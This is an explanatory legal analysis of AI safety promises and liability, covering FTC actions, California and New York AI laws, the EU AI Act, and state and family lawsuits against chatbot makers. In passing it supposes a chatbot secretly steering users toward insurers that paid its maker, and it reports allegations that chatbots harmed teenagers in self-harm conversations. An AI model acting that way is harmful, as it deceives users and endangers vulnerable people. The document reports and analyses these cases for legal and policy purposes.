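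The FTC's best argument for dropping the Rytr order is that almost any tool can help someone lie. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, pointed out that the reasoning behind the order would also condemn the makers of pencils and printers. Even a small company that can't foresee every misuse of its product can make sure its own advertising is true. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, also supports using Section 5 against express claims about AI that can be proven false.

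The pencil comparison is weaker when the toolmaker can see what its customers are doing. Some Rytr subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. No one could honestly review that many of their own purchases, so Rytr's records arguably gave it reason to suspect fraud. The FTC was right that the complaint hadn't proved this. But a limit on the number of reviews per customer would have dealt with the suspicious accounts and left the tool available to everyone else.

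The narrower course also makes a company's own promises the easiest basis for a case. If two companies are equally careless with their chatbots, the one that advertised its safety tests is more open to a legal case than the one that made no such claims.

The proposed statement on steering drew broader opposition. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the statement would make the government an "arbiter of truth". The National Consumer Law Center argues in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the FTC wrongly treats efforts to remove bias as reducing a system's accuracy.

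There is a good case for part of the proposal. If a chatbot secretly favoured insurers that paid its maker, users would want to know, and ordinary deception law should cover it. The problem is how the FTC decides what users expect. It infers a promise of objectivity partly from the general purpose of AI systems, although in Rytr it refused to assume harm that nobody had shown. Its position would be stronger if it relied on what each company had told its customers.

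### Laws that make the promise compulsory

Deception law punishes a false promise but doesn't require a company to make one. Several newer laws do, or impose the duty directly.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
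| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Publish and follow a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts; added protections for known minors | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most powerful models | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
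| EU AI Act, human oversight | Suppliers and business users of high-risk systems | Design the system for human oversight and assign competent people to it | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large firms | 2 December 2027 for the listed areas; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

SB 53 comes closest to turning a responsible AI policy into law. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. If it changes the framework materially, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. However, the framework only has to cover catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Promises about rental applications or fake invoices fall outside that scope.

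SB 243 deals with harm to individual users. They can enforce it themselves without waiting for a regulator to act, as Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. The law's definition of a companion depends partly on whether a chatbot can meet someone's social needs, so the household assistant could fall within it if it chats warmly with lonely users, though its maker might argue that it isn't a companion.

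The EU has postponed its oversight duties for the listed high-risk areas from August 2026 to December 2027. A European company that promises human review can't ignore the subject until then, because the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions, under which Uber was fined, already apply.

Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, breaking a pledge can also count as misleading consumers. This applies when a company breaks a code of conduct it has advertised following and the breach is likely to affect what people buy. The commitment must be "firm" and "capable of being verified", so an aspiration doesn't count. "We pursue AI responsibly" probably wouldn't qualify, but "an outside firm tests each new model" could.

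The Trump administration wants to replace state AI laws with a single national policy. A December 2025 executive order directed the FTC to address state laws that require changes to AI's "truthful outputs". When the FTC announced its proposed policy statement, it named Colorado's AI law and argued that federal law overrides such laws where they conflict. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and a policy statement only explains how the agency interprets its own powers. Companies should therefore keep following the state laws unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them. SB 53 and SB 243 are also harder to challenge than Colorado's law, because they mainly require companies to publish information and protect at-risk users.

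### State attorneys general

The first large test of AI safety claims may come from the states. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they ignored safety warnings and put children at risk. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects the case to serve as a "playbook" for others.

On 14 October, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana began coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to Kampmark's *Defective Products* (2026), they allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe, reliable and suitable for teenagers when it wasn't. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). The suits are less than two months old, and the allegations are unproven. Virginia and Oregon have made similar claims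 about Grok's safeguards.

The states' cases resemble the sample sentences more than any of the FTC's four settlements do. "Suitable for teenagers" is much more specific than "we care about safety", and a court can compare it with the company's own test results. The states would have a strong argument if OpenAI's tests showed frequent failures with teenage users while it advertised the product to them. Publishing the tests would be a good defence if they showed few failures.

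State suits can also cost companies far more. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first act of deception, and Workado's order included no payment. Workado would face a penalty, of up to $53,088 per violation, only if it breached the order. Arizona can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, including the first. If a court counted 50,000 misled subscribers as separate violations, the maximum would be $500 million. Companies have reason to take such sums seriously. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

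### Private suits

Families have also sued over deaths they link to chatbots. Companion-chatbot companies have settled five wrongful-death cases, according to Mills. The best-known case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had used Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of his mother's case go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

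A product-liability claim doesn't require a broken promise. A family can argue that the product was unreasonably dangerous or that the company failed to warn them, even if the company never published a policy.

Companies can use their policies as a defence. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. In its formal answer, OpenAI said its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using the service for self-harm. This is a poor use of a policy, because a rule against self-harm can't do much for a teenager in crisis, and OpenAI was in a better position than he was to make the product respond safely. Canada's privacy commissioner rejected a similar attempt to put the main responsibility on Grok's users.

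### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

After reading these cases, a cautious lawyer might tell a company to replace "we red-team every release" with "we are committed to rigorous testing". The FTC would find the new sentence much harder to disprove, but customers would learn less from it.

There is little direct evidence that liability has already had this effect on AI policies. Several developers have weakened their promises to pause, but Anthropic cited competitors as the reason for its change. Privacy law has a longer record. California has required commercial websites to post privacy policies since 2004, and the FTC can act against a company that breaks its own policy. Nearly every large site now has a privacy policy, but many say only what the company "may" do with people's data.

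Vague wording gives a company only limited protection, because it is no defence to a claim that the product was defective, and business customers can demand specific promises in their contracts. Consumers can choose between chatbots but can't negotiate the terms, so competition alone may not produce precise promises.

A law that requires companies to publish their policies stops them from staying silent, but they can still be vague unless the law also specifies what to publish. SB 53 lists the subjects that a framework must cover but lets the company choose most of its own standards. A stronger rule for consumer products would require specific facts, such as the version tested, the number of attempts and failures, and any release that skipped the test. Companies would then have to answer the same questions, and none could gain by being less clear.

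The law should also protect companies that make honest mistakes, or they will publish as little as they can. SB 53 exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The FTC's test has no such general exemption, although a company is much safer if it has sound evidence for its claim.

Even under current law, a company can be specific without taking on much risk if it describes what it has done and avoids words like "every" and "always". For the household assistant, it could write:

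> An outside firm tested version 4.2 for 212 hours in March. The assistant paid 3 of 600 fake invoices. We have updated it twice since then, and the firm has not tested those updates.

The company can check each of these sentences before publishing it and keep the firm's report as evidence. But it has to keep the notice up to date. If it releases version 5 and leaves the old result on the product page, customers may reasonably assume that the result applies to version 5.
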